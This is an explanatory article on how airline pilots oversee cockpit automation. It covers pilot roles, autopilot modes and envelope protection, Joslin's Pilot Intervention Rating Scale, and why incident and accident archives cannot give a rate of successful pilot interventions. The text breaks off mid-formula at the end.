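# Pilot intervention and automation in aircraft: what incidents show about human oversight

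## How pilots and automation share the flying

Automation does most of the flying on a modern airliner, and two pilots supervise it. Automation here means any onboard system that controls the aircraft, guides it or manages its systems without continuous pilot input. Almost all of it follows fixed rules written by engineers and does not learn from experience. Pilots can interrupt or override most of it, and sometimes they have to. Accident investigators and safety agencies have decades of records of flights on which crews corrected the automation, failed to notice that it had gone wrong, or overrode it when it was right. These records are good evidence of how well people oversee machines that nearly always work.

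*Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, estimates that pilots fly with automation engaged about 90–95% of the time, and by hand mostly during take-off and landing. IATA gives this as a typical figure, not a measurement of any particular fleet. Time is a poor guide to the importance of manual flying, which includes the minutes closest to the ground.

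### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

At any moment, one of the two pilots is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The captain and first officer can swap these roles, but the captain stays responsible for the flight in either role. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, defines the pilot flying as the one whose primary task is to control and manage the flight path. The pilot monitoring's primary task is to watch that path and how the other pilot manages it. Radio calls and looking after the aircraft's systems are secondary tasks for both pilots.

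In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether by hand or through the automation, and should hand over control before taking on anything distracting. The pilot monitoring calls out deviations and intervenes if the pilot flying does not correct them in time. For example, the FAA suggests a rule that the pilot monitoring takes over after two challenges without a correction.

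Monitoring seems to matter a good deal. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) includes an independent safety organisation's report on observers who rated crews from the cockpit. Crews rated "poor" or "marginal" for monitoring and cross-checking had three times as many mismanaged errors as crews rated good or outstanding. The true gap could be smaller, because observers may have marked down a crew's monitoring after seeing it mishandle an error.

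### One flight, stage by stage

Before departure, the pilots enter data into the flight management system, a computer that holds the route and the aircraft's performance data and uses them to calculate a path and speeds. Each pilot should check the other's entries, because if one of them enters a wrong weight, the computer will still use it in its calculations.

**Take-off.** The pilot flying lines the aircraft up and applies take-off thrust. On many types the autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, then adjusts the engines to the calculated setting. The pilot flying keeps to the centre line and raises the nose at the calculated speed. Both pilots check the engines and the airspeed, and the pilot monitoring retracts the landing gear. In ordinary airline service, the autopilot does not steer the take-off. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, though, the pilot's stick or control column has no direct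 mechanical link to the control surfaces. Flight control computers read the pilot's input and send electrical signals that move them.

During the climb, usually within a few minutes of takeoff, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which takes over moving the control surfaces. The autothrottle controls engine power, and the flight management system supplies the route and target speeds. When a controller tells the crew to stop climbing at a certain altitude, a pilot enters it on a panel below the windscreen and the autopilot levels the aircraft off there. IATA considers the last 1,000 feet before a level-off a period of high vulnerability, in which pilots have little time to catch a deviation and should avoid secondary tasks.

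**Cruise.** The autopilot holds the altitude and follows the route. The pilots keep track of fuel, weather and possible diversion airports. Towards the end of the cruise, the pilot monitoring sets up the flight management system for the arrival, and the pilot flying briefs the approach.

**Descent.** The flight management system calculates where the descent should begin, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude until a controller clears it to a lower altitude and a pilot commands the descent.

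During the approach, the autopilot can follow a radio beam down towards the runway while the pilots extend the flaps and landing gear. On most flights, the pilot flying then disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In fog, the aircraft can land itself if both it and the airport have the necessary equipment. The crew sets up the automatic landing and must be ready to abandon it.

### Modes

An autopilot always operates in one or more modes, each of which controls the aircraft by different rules or towards a different target. Usually several modes run together, with one controlling the engines, one controlling left and right movement, and one controlling up and down movement.

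The choice of mode matters because it determines how the aircraft controls its speed. In some modes the autothrottle holds the speed by changing the thrust. In others the thrust stays fixed and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the crew asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain in a mode that holds a set rate of climb, the autopilot keeps the nose up and the speed falls. In a mode that holds speed with the nose, the aircraft maintains its speed but climbs more slowly.

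Pilots read the current modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels usually at the top of each pilot's main flight display. It shows which modes are engaged (in control now) and which are armed (ready to take over when a condition is met). A label can change when a pilot presses a button or automatically, for instance as the aircraft nears a selected altitude, so many airlines have pilots call out each change. An industry committee that advises the FAA considered the callout less important than knowing what the mode will do to the aircraft and which mode is likely to follow.

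### Angle of attack and the protected envelope

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a point, beyond which the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, lift falls, and the wing stalls, even if the engines are running normally. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which can feel wrong in an aircraft that is already dropping. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up, so pilots guard against a stall mostly by watching their airspeed, and many airliners do not display the angle itself. Loss of control in flight, which includes stalls, accounts for 108 of the 270 fatal accidents that IATA counted between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category.

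Flight envelope protection is software meant to prevent this. The envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and angles of attack within which the aircraft is controllable and structurally safe. Airbus extended this protection to all the critical limits when it brought digital fly-by-wire to the A320 in 1988, according to the company's *Flight envelope protection* (2023). On the larger A330, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, the computers limit the nose to 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, and the bank to 67 degrees even with the sidestick hard over. Protection against a high angle of attack takes priority over the rest. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the maximum permitted angle of attack. The autopilot disconnects, and a related function called alpha floor can apply full thrust automatically.

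Airbus says the latest generations of aircraft with such protection have reduced loss-of-control accidents by 89%. This is a manufacturer's figure, and those aircraft also differ from older ones in their displays, engines and crew training, so it cannot show how much of the reduction is due to the protection alone.

### When the computers reject their sensors

Protection depends on accurate measurements. An A330 has three sources of airspeed, and its flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one source differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and use the average of the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a simpler control law.

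A control law is the set of rules that turns a movement of the stick into a movement of the control surfaces. Under "normal law", Airbus's everyday setting, the pilot uses the stick to command a manoeuvre, and every protection is available. "Alternate law" keeps some of these functions. Depending on what has failed, the aircraft loses its pitch limits, then its bank limits, and in some cases its protection against a high angle of attack, leaving the crew with a stall warning instead. Under "direct law", the surfaces follow the stick, and the autopilot and all the protections are unavailable. Boeing's 777 has a similar series of modes, and the autopilot and envelope protection are already unavailable in the middle one, "secondary mode".

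It is not entirely clear from the published descriptions how easily an aircraft reaches this state. Airbus states that the protections survive any single system failure, but SKYbrary lists a single elevator fault and a single air-data fault among those that put an A330 into the milder form of alternate law.

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law, according to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The system reacted as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft, which no longer had angle-of-attack protection, then stalled and crashed.

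The design thus gives pilots fewer safeguards when their instruments are least reliable. There seems to be no easy way round this, because software that keeps acting on a false measurement can push the nose the wrong way, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Who has the last word

Airbus and Boeing handle the limits of the flight envelope differently. In normal law, an Airbus will not exceed its limits however hard the pilot pulls. In a 777, the controls grow heavier and warnings appear as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it.

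The argument for a hard limit is that it lets a pilot escaping wind shear or rising ground pull the stick fully back at once and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge where the stall begins. The argument for a soft limit is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a crew may one day need to exceed the aircraft's structural limits to save it. A soft limit also lets the pilot override the computers if they have the wrong data.

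The contrast between Airbus and Boeing is smaller than it sounds. Both companies tell crews to take control when the aircraft does not do what they expect. An Airbus in direct law no longer enforces any limits, and Boeing's 737 MAX had a function that moved the tailplane without a command from the pilot.

### Four steps of authority

It helps to sort functions by what a pilot has to do before something happens.

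| The system | If the pilots do nothing | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| advises | nothing happens | The Airbus low-energy warning, a voice repeating "speed" |
| acts after consent | nothing happens | A descent that the flight management system has calculated and a pilot must command |
| acts unless vetoed | the action goes ahead | The 777's autopilot, once engaged, turning at the next point on the route; moving the controls against it disengages it |
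| acts on its own | the action goes ahead, whatever the pilots want | Airbus angle-of-attack protection in normal law |

The largest change comes between systems that need the crew's consent to act and those that act unless the crew vetoes them. If the crew is inattentive, the first kind waits, while the second goes ahead.

The steps describe functions, and one aircraft has functions on all of them. A single problem can even climb the scale: if an Airbus gets slow near the ground the crew first hears the warning, and if their response is too weak, alpha floor adds the thrust. The FAA is wary of ranking whole cockpits by "levels of automation" for much this reason, since pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that fit no simple ladder. (Europe's regulator has drawn up separate levels for AI.)

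Some functions on airliners are already fully automated, meaning that they sense, decide and act without a pilot's command or consent. Examples are angle-of-attack protection and the automatic switch to a simpler control law. No airliner as a whole is fully automated. Pilots still make the take-off, accept or refuse controllers' instructions, choose the automation modes, decide whether to divert, and deal with failures that no checklist covers.

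### Incidents, accidents and who records them

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules on investigation, defines three classes of occurrence. An **accident** happens between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left. It involves a death or serious injury, an aircraft that is missing or cannot be reached, or damage that affects the aircraft's strength or flying qualities and would normally need major repair. An **incident** is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects, or could affect, safety. A **serious incident** is an incident whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable.

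A serious incident differs from an accident only in its result, so the official classification reflects harm more than danger. An otherwise routine flight is classed as an accident if a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence, while two airliners that miss each other by a few metres may have had only a serious incident.

The state where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. If the accident happens over international waters, the state of registry investigates, which is why France's BEA investigated the 2009 crash. The BEA's American counterpart is the National Transportation Safety Board. These bodies look for causes to prevent similar accidents, and they leave blame to the courts. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Jean-Paul Troadec, then the BEA's director, told a safety forum that much of the public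 had still expected his investigators to say who was guilty.

Investigators never see most of what goes wrong in the air. Voluntary schemes collect reports of these events, and many airlines run their own. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential database that NASA runs for pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. An event gets into the ASRS only if somebody noticed it and thought it worth writing up, so the database will usually not include an automation error that the whole crew missed.

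## What counts as a pilot intervention and as escalation

Pilots change what the automation is doing all the time, and most of these changes have nothing to do with danger. A pilot might disconnect the autopilot at 1,000 feet to land by hand, as normally planned, or disconnect it because it is steering towards a hill. Anyone who wants to count interventions prompted by danger needs a rule for telling them apart from routine ones.

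### Joslin's definition

Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed a definition of pilot intervention in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). An action counts if it interrupts or overrides a task that automation is carrying out or has ignored, and by doing so mitigates a threat or an undesired aircraft state and maintains safety margins. A threat is an event, condition or error that must be managed to maintain those margins. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or other condition that has already reduced those margins.

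The part about ignored tasks matters because automation often fails by leaving something undone. If an autopilot climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off, the pilot who pushes the nose down is mostly supplying a missing action. Pilot intervention here therefore means a crew action that interrupts, overrides or replaces what automation is doing, to keep or restore a safety margin.

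When he applied his definition to real reports, Joslin, in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* (2026), a talk to a flight-test safety workshop, left out four kinds of event:

- a pilot fixing his or her own mistake
- a pilot fixing the other pilot's mistake
- a pilot refusing a controller's instruction, for instance to descend towards a mountain
- a controller telling a pilot to correct something, such as a climb past the cleared altitude

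In the remaining cases, a person corrects a machine. The boundary is blurry because many automation problems start with a person. Suppose a pilot enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot climbs towards it as commanded, and the pilot notices and stops the climb. The pilot has interrupted automation to restore a margin, but has also corrected their own mistake, so Joslin would leave the event out. Excluding such events seems right for a typing slip, but less clearly right when a pilot picks a mode without understanding what it will do, since the designer of a confusing display may share the blame.

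### EASA's wider term

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar term, "human intervention", much more broadly. In its 2024 bulletin to airlines, *Reporting of Occurrences Involving Human Interventions Linked to Flight Deck Design* (2023-08R1), the term means any action by the flight crew that preceded a safety-related occurrence, whether or not the action involved automation or helped.

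The bulletin is broad because manufacturers certify airliners on assumptions about crew behaviour that airlines generally don't know. EASA wants airlines to tell the manufacturer about occurrences in which crew behaviour played a part, so that the manufacturer can compare that behaviour with what it assumed. EASA also recommends reporting similar events that instructors see in simulators.

EASA lists the ways in which a crew's response can go wrong:

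- **Perception.** The crew misses a signal, misreads it or notices it too late. The signal may be something they see, hear or feel, such as the shaking of the control column that warns of a stall.
- **Planning.** The crew forms no plan, forms a wrong one, or decides too late.
- **Execution.** The crew acts too early or too late, takes the steps in the wrong order, moves the wrong lever, moves the right lever the wrong way, or handles it clumsily. Sometimes a crew means to act and never does.
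- **Communication.** The crew passes on wrong or unclear information, or none.

Several of these, such as a crew never hearing a warning, are not actions, although EASA's definition begins with "any action". The list is still useful for showing how interventions in the narrower sense fail. But nobody should add EASA's human interventions to Joslin's pilot interventions, because many of EASA's are things crews did as they got into trouble.

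### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

Joslin also designed a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to grade interventions on test flights of aircraft with AI systems and record where the machine falls short of a human pilot. He complained that the usual systems for classifying safety reports have categories for pilots' errors but only free-text boxes for what pilots did well. His scale copies the layout of the older Cooper-Harper and Bedford scales, which test pilots use to rate an aircraft's handling and their workload, respectively.

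The evaluator follows a decision tree. If the pilot did not intervene, the evaluator notes a normal condition with no pilot action and stops. If the pilot intervened but the flight could continue under normal procedures, the event is level 1. If the flight could not continue under normal procedures, the event is level 3 if the aircraft, or anyone on board or on the ground, was in danger, and level 2 otherwise.

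The last choice is between an odd score and the even score one above it. The score is odd if the pilot used an existing procedure from a checklist or flight manual, and even if the pilot adapted a procedure or made up a new one.

| Level | Condition | What the intervention avoided | Existing procedure | Ad hoc procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Inconvenience, with no safety consequences | 1 | 2 |
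| 2 | Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The numbers only give an order, so a 6 is not twice as serious as a 3, and an average score would mean little. Joslin gives the same caution about the older scales. Level 1 also fits awkwardly with his definition, because it is hard to see what threat the pilot mitigated if losing the margin would have had no safety consequences. Presumably he means that a flight with a wide enough margin can lose some of it harmlessly.

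In his talk, Joslin added a rule that can override the tree's result. Any intervention in a critical phase of flight, which he takes to be take-off and departure or approach and landing, goes to level 3, however simple the manoeuvre. So does anything involving a possible collision or an unusual attitude. He reasons that a small correction 50 feet above the ground is not equivalent to the same correction at cruising altitude.

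He gave three examples from pilots' reports:

The flight director, a cue on the main display that shows the pilot where to steer, indicated that the aircraft was on course, but the pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway. This happened on approach, so it is level 3. Joslin scored it 5.

An aircraft was flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet. US rules limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so the pilot slowed down. The flight carried on normally, and the score was 1.

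In one case away from the ground, the pilot stepped in to keep the aircraft from exceeding a speed limit. Joslin scored this 3 and said the non-critical phase of flight had made it a 3 instead of a 1, but a non-critical phase never raises a score. A better reason is that exceeding the aircraft's own limits can damage it, which makes the condition abnormal.

The score in the second example depends heavily on the critical-phase rule. An airliner at 7,000 feet is usually climbing away from an airport or descending towards one. The FAA's "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at busy times, treats all flight below 10,000 feet except cruise as critical. By that standard, the score would be 5 instead of 1. Joslin's list of phases doesn't include heights, so two careful evaluators could give the same event scores at nearly opposite ends of the scale. When an audience member asked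 whether breaking a speed limit was really a safety matter, Joslin said it depended on the context, since the aircraft might have been catching up with another one.

### The trial on ASRS reports

Joslin could not get flight-test reports, which are often proprietary, so he tried the scale on ASRS reports. He searched for reports containing forms of both "automation" and "intervention" and got 139 hits, dating from the 1980s to 2024. The two words can appear together in a report about something else, so someone had to read the hits. According to the abstract of *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System Reports*, 35 of them described a pilot intervening in an automated task. Each of the 35 was scored on what the threat would have led to if the pilot had not intervened.

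The abstract and the talk don't match very well in how they describe the results. The abstract reports a "preponderance" of high scores, which correspond to an emergency. In the talk, Joslin called the result "kind of an even split" between emergency and normal interventions. He showed the breakdown on a slide but didn't read out the counts, and the abstract doesn't include them.

Both descriptions could just about be true. If 18 of the 35 reports were emergencies, they would be a bare majority. At least one report, the overspeed, was abnormal, so up to 16 could have been normal, and 18 to 16 is close to even. A reader might take "preponderance" to mean 28 or 30 emergencies, but then the talk's description would be wrong. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion than that roughly half the reports reached level 3.

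Even that half partly reflects the scoring rule. The abstract's main finding is that automated systems could not cope with large deviations in track, speed, altitude or attitude in critical phases of flight. But the rule automatically puts every intervention in a critical phase at level 3, so a high share of emergencies may only show that pilots tend to intervene near airports. The search would also have missed a report that said "I disconnected the autopilot and levelled off", nobody checks the accuracy of ASRS reports, and pilots choose what to report. Neither account mentions a second evaluator, so it is unclear whether another person would have given the same scores.

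The 35 reports in Joslin's trial scored from 1 to 5. None earned a 6, the score for an emergency that a pilot solved with an improvised procedure, and every emergency in the sample had an existing procedure. Joslin didn't dwell on this result, though he argues for keeping people in the cockpit because of their "practical intelligence, judgment, and creativity" in situations that no procedure covers. Such situations are rare and 35 reports could easily miss them, so the result doesn't refute him. But his trial supports a more modest claim, that pilots catch automation errors, which may well be the harder part, and then apply what they have learned.

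### Escalation as a race

Escalation is an event's progress from an anomaly to an unsafe aircraft state, and then to an incident or accident. It is separate from severity, which is how bad the outcome was. For example, a near miss has escalated a long way even though it harmed nobody.

ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide to scoring safety events, uses the term "undesirable operational state" for the point at which only luck or a successful recovery can prevent an accident. Before that point, the crew can still avoid the danger.

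Whether they manage depends largely on time. The crew has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. They win the race if

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) + *t*(recover) < *T*

where *T* is the time from the start of the anomaly until the outcome is fixed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An airliner is on approach at 140 knots when a fault leaves its engines idling. The speed falls by one knot every second, and the wing will stall at 110 knots, so *T* is 30 seconds. The crew takes 10 seconds to notice the falling speed, 5 to realise that the autothrottle is not responding, and 2 to push the thrust levers forward. The engines need another 8 seconds to build up power, and for simplicity we assume the speed keeps falling at the same rate during that time. The total is 25 seconds, so the aircraft recovers at 115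 knots, 5 seconds before it would have stalled.

If the crew notice after 16 seconds instead of 10, perhaps because a radio call distracted them, and do everything else just as well, the total is 31 seconds and the aircraft stalls. The engines' 8 seconds can't be shortened, so the crew's last chance to act comes 22 seconds after the fault. This second crew take the right action but move the levers at 23 seconds, one second too late.

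EASA's categories correspond to terms in this sum. Missing a signal lengthens detection, indecision lengthens diagnosis, and taking steps in the wrong order lengthens the action. The four terms can vary, and they needn't come in sequence. A pilot who sees the speed falling can push the levers first and look for the cause afterwards, which would save 5 seconds in the example. The crew can also change *T*. Lowering the nose makes the speed fall more slowly but uses up height, while raising it brings the stall closer.

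For that reason, having enough time is necessary but not sufficient. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, model the likelihood that pilots will fail to carry out a procedure because they ran out of time, made a mistake, or both. The inequality describes only running out of time, so it doesn't cover a crew that has minutes to spare but shuts down the wrong engine.

### Hard cases

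A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and lowers the nose, wrongly believing the climb is too steep, has still intervened, because the definition depends on what the pilot was trying to do. Joslin's article in Defense Acquisition Magazine requires someone to check whether each intervention was appropriate or reduced the safety margin. However, his scale grades only what the pilot avoided, which in this case is nothing, and has no score for harm. Interventions therefore can't be counted as successes until someone has checked them.

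In a **precautionary go-around**, the crew abandons a landing and climbs away to be safe. Whether this counts as an intervention depends on who or what caused the problem. It plainly counts if the autopilot had left the aircraft too high and fast. Joslin's exclusions rule it out if the crew had set up the approach badly or a controller told them to go around. If the pilot was flying by hand with no automation guiding the approach, there was nothing to override.

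The scoring is a bigger problem than the classification. A go-around that counts gets a 5 because it takes place in a critical phase and follows a standard procedure, even if the landing would almost certainly have been uneventful. A crew that uses the published escape manoeuvre to pull up seconds before hitting a hill also gets a 5. Airlines want crews to go around early and without embarrassment, and a scale that treats each go-around as an averted emergency gives a poor picture of how dangerous flying is.

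A pilot can supervise the automation as intended without intervening. Suppose the aircraft begins an unexpected turn, and the pilot checks the route, sees that the turn is correct and leaves the autopilot alone. By definition this is not an intervention, and Joslin's tree ends at its first question. A pilot who was looking out of the side window and missed the turn would leave the same record, as would one who disliked the turn but hesitated. EASA's list separates the last two cases, as a failure to detect and a failure to carry out an intended action, but an analyst would have to know what the pilots were thinking to use it. Any measure of oversight that counts only interventions misses decisions to leave the automation alone, which are presumably far more common.

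### The outcome that nobody observed

Judging whether a pilot saved a flight requires an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. The first estimate often comes from the pilot who intervened, who is not neutral.

Accident investigators have the same problem when they decide whether an incident was serious. Annex 13 has included a method for this since 2020, and Hong Kong's investigators, the AAIA, have adopted it. They ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, and then how many defences remained to prevent one. The event is a serious incident if an accident was credible and few or no defences remained, or only luck prevented it.

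The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) considers two aircraft that come too close on a possible collision course. If both had collision-avoidance equipment and both crews followed its instructions, the defences were probably effective and this was an ordinary incident. If the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other and the controller noticed only at that moment, it was a serious incident. The Bureau wants investigators to consider the most credible outcome, not the worst, since otherwise every incident would look like a catastrophe.

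This method treats the crew as one of the defences, whereas Joslin's scale rates what would have happened without the pilot's action. Investigators can therefore class an event as an ordinary incident when it rates a 5 on Joslin's scale. For the misleading runway guidance, an investigator might reason that a crew who could see the runway would almost always notice the error, and could still go around if they noticed late. Both judgements can be correct, because Joslin's scale measures how much depended on the pilot, while the investigator judges how close the flight came to an accident. ICAO concedes that judging the remaining defences is still partly subjective, even for experts.

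The number of accidents that pilots prevented depends heavily on the estimated chance that each event would have ended in an accident without them. Suppose pilots intervened 1,000 times, again an invented number. They prevented about 500 accidents if that chance was even, but only about one if it was one in a thousand. The written reports might look the same in both cases. Butler's *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety* quotes Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, as saying that pilot intervention has "kept millions of flights safe". That may be true if "safe" means comfortably within the margins, but it can't mean that millions of aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Nobody has a count of the ones that would have. A fair total would also subtract the accidents that pilots caused by intervening when they shouldn't have.

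The effect of an intervention also depends on the alternative it is compared with. If this pilot had not acted at this moment, the other pilot might have done so a few seconds later, or a warning might have sounded. If there had been no pilots on board, those defences would be missing, but engineers would also have designed the aircraft differently. Evidence about what would happen if one pilot had not acted doesn't settle what would happen without pilots, although people often use it that way.

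Investigators can partly work out what would have happened if the pilot had not intervened. EASA asks airlines to report who detected the problem, when and how, and to include flight-recorder data where crew privacy rules allow it. With good enough data, engineers can reproduce the fault in a simulator without touching the controls. This shows where the aircraft would have gone, but not what the other pilot would have done. EASA also asks whether similar events have happened before and whether they led to unsafe conditions. Earlier flights with the same fault and a different crew are probably the closest anyone can get to observing what would have happened otherwise, though the weather, height and crew workload will rarely match.

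## How often pilots correct malfunctions and automation errors

On about one airline flight in five, the crew has to manage equipment that has failed or is working improperly. The figure comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a US working group on flight deck automation with members from the FAA, aircraft manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. It is probably the best measure of how often pilots deal with faulty equipment. Nobody has a comparable measure of how often they succeed, although one widely quoted number looks like one.

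### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

The 20% figure comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the threats the crew faces and the errors it makes. The organisation behind the audits gave the working group combined results from 9,155 flights worldwide, so 20% is roughly 1,800 flights on which observers recorded a malfunction as a threat.

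Automation accounts for an unknown share of these malfunctions. PARC/CAST defined a malfunction as equipment that fails to work or works improperly, so both a dead radio and a failed engine count. The definition seems to exclude cases where an autopilot works as designed but does something the crew did not expect.

The working group's first finding was that pilots often reduce many kinds of risk, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Some of its examples are mundane. If an aircraft can't automatically correct its calculated position on the runway, regulators may let the crew check on a map that the position is accurate to within 1,000 feet. Some of the holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong, and pilots are supposed to catch the errors by checking the patterns against another source. Only one flight in ten follows the plan the crew originally entered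 into the computer.

Crews usually have a checklist for a malfunction, and PARC/CAST found that they manage malfunctions successfully in normal operations. The group worried more about failures that no checklist covers, or that call for several checklists at once. Some interviewees thought such failures might be becoming more common. Modern cockpit systems share so much data that one bad sensor can cause misleading indications in several places, and manufacturers can't test every combination.

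The group also read the final reports on 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", its term for events that a formal board investigated but that did not qualify as accidents. Investigators identified a manual handling error as a factor in over 60% of the accidents. In about a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation, and some were reluctant to intervene. Some of the handling errors came after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected and the crew failed to take over properly, in some cases because they hadn't noticed the disconnection. Such accidents are recorded as pilot error, although they are also partly failures to intervene.

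Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents, or about four, and in over half of the major incidents. The accident figure is lower than the 20% for normal flights, probably because observers note any malfunction that might complicate a flight, while accident boards list only those that contributed to the accident. If so, most of the malfunctions in the 20% were probably minor. PARC/CAST had also selected accidents that involved managing the flight path, and four cases are too few to show that malfunctions make accidents less likely. It warned that its percentages describe only the events it reviewed and are not frequencies for all accidents or incidents.

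### What pilots report

Pilots' voluntary reports far outnumber accident reports. The ASRS alone was receiving an average of 1,964 a week when Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues reviewed the available data for NASA in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Pilots often explain in these reports what they were thinking, which a flight recorder can't capture.

*Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a doctoral thesis from TU Wien, is the largest recent study of automation in these reports. It analysed 496 first-hand pilot reports from 2017 to 2024, with special attention to cases where automation failed or degraded unexpectedly. The problems included breaches of altitude limits and airspace boundaries, low or unstable approaches, terrain warnings, and mistakes in programming the flight management system. Pilots also described distraction,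 dependence on the autopilot and loss of flying skill.

The thesis includes a check that different readers classified the reports in the same way, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance))

Here *p*(observed) is how often two readers agree and *p*(chance) is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of reports and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.7. Being able to measure agreement is an advantage over using one reader, as Joslin's trial appears to have done. But high agreement only shows that the readers understood the reports the same way, and the reports themselves may still be wrong.

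Smaller studies have examined particular kinds of event. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, used ASRS reports to classify the ways automation surprises pilots, such as by raising an alert or moving the controls unexpectedly. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, analysed 20 ASRS reports to understand what pilots contribute to safety (FAA, 2023). Twenty reports can show how crews recover from trouble, but they are far too few to estimate how often they do.

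Two studies that did count causes came to nearly opposite conclusions about whether the machine or the pilot was the main problem.

Taylor, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Automation Errors in Part 91 Operations*, searched the ASRS for the word "automation" in reports of US flights outside airline service, such as private flying and instruction, from 2007 to 2018. They put the 161 reports they found into four groups:

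| Main cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on automation | 73 | 45% |
| Air traffic control | 42 | 26% |
| Automation malfunction | 34 | 21% |
| Lack of training or familiarity | 12 | 7% |

"Dependence" is a broad label here. The specific cause was distraction in 36 of the 73 cases and failure to override the automation in only 5. Taylor's team concluded that complacency was a bigger problem than malfunctions.

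At a safety forum, Scheck (2023) presented a survey by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. Of the survey's 1,428 usable reports, 77% concerned inappropriate behaviour by an automated system, most often the autopilot and related functions. The rest concerned operational issues or unsuitable procedures.

American private pilots and European airline pilots use different equipment, which might explain part of the gap, but I suspect the framing explains more of it.

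The survey's title, "Pilots as Resource for System Resilience", encourages pilots to describe times they corrected a machine's failure. Pilots who write to the ASRS, however, have often just broken an altitude limit and are explaining how it happened. Scheck recommends in the slides treating the survey as mainly qualitative, because it used open questions and the answers varied a lot. Taylor's team noted that some of their 161 reports did not involve automation errors.

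### Which events become reports

Pilots don't report everything they notice. Holbrook and colleagues found that pilots and controllers saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they had little reason to report it. A pilot who spots a wrong altitude in the computer and corrects it in three seconds will probably not file a report.

Pilots may also report some mistakes more readily than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots and found that the number of reports depended on the type of failure behind the incident. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce for incidents that came from poor decisions. Some kinds of failure may be rarer, but pilots may also find a slip of the hand easier to admit than bad judgement.

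Oza, Stephens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing Several Non-Traditional Data Sources for Value in Aviation Safety* that published ASRS reports leave out the aircraft's registration, the location and the exact time to protect the reporter. As a result, researchers can't easily match a report to radar or flight-recorder data. They also can't take a set of events from the recorder data and count how many of those events pilots reported.

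### Why the archives yield no success rate

The ASRS is also limited because it accepts reports of incidents but not accidents. Accident files have the opposite limit, since they contain only flights on which the defences failed.

Suppose a million flights produce 1,000 automation faults. Crews catch 990 and miss 10, so the true success rate is 99%. Two of the missed faults end in accidents, while the other eight do no harm and go unnoticed. Of the 990 catches, five come so late that investigators treat them as serious incidents. One in ten of the crews that catch a fault reports it to the ASRS, for a total of 99 reports. Observers ride on 1,000 of the flights and would encounter one fault on average.

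| Record | Faults caught | Faults missed | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Accident reports | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Accident and serious-incident reports | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| ASRS reports | 99 | 0 | 100% |
| Observers on 1,000 flights | 1 | 0 | 100%, from one fault |

Real ASRS reports are less clear-cut than this, because in many of them the crew or a controller caught the fault only after the aircraft had strayed from its altitude or route. Whether such a case counts as a success depends on how success is defined.

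Now suppose that crews catch only 900 of the 1,000 faults. If they report 11% of those catches, ASRS again receives 99 reports. If 2% of the 100 missed faults end in accidents, there are again two accidents. An analyst with both archives would see the same 99 reports and two accidents, although crews now miss ten times as many faults.

In general, if there are *N* faults, crews catch a share *c* of them and report a share *r* of the catches, and a share *a* of the missed faults end in accidents, then

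reports = *N* × *c* × *r*

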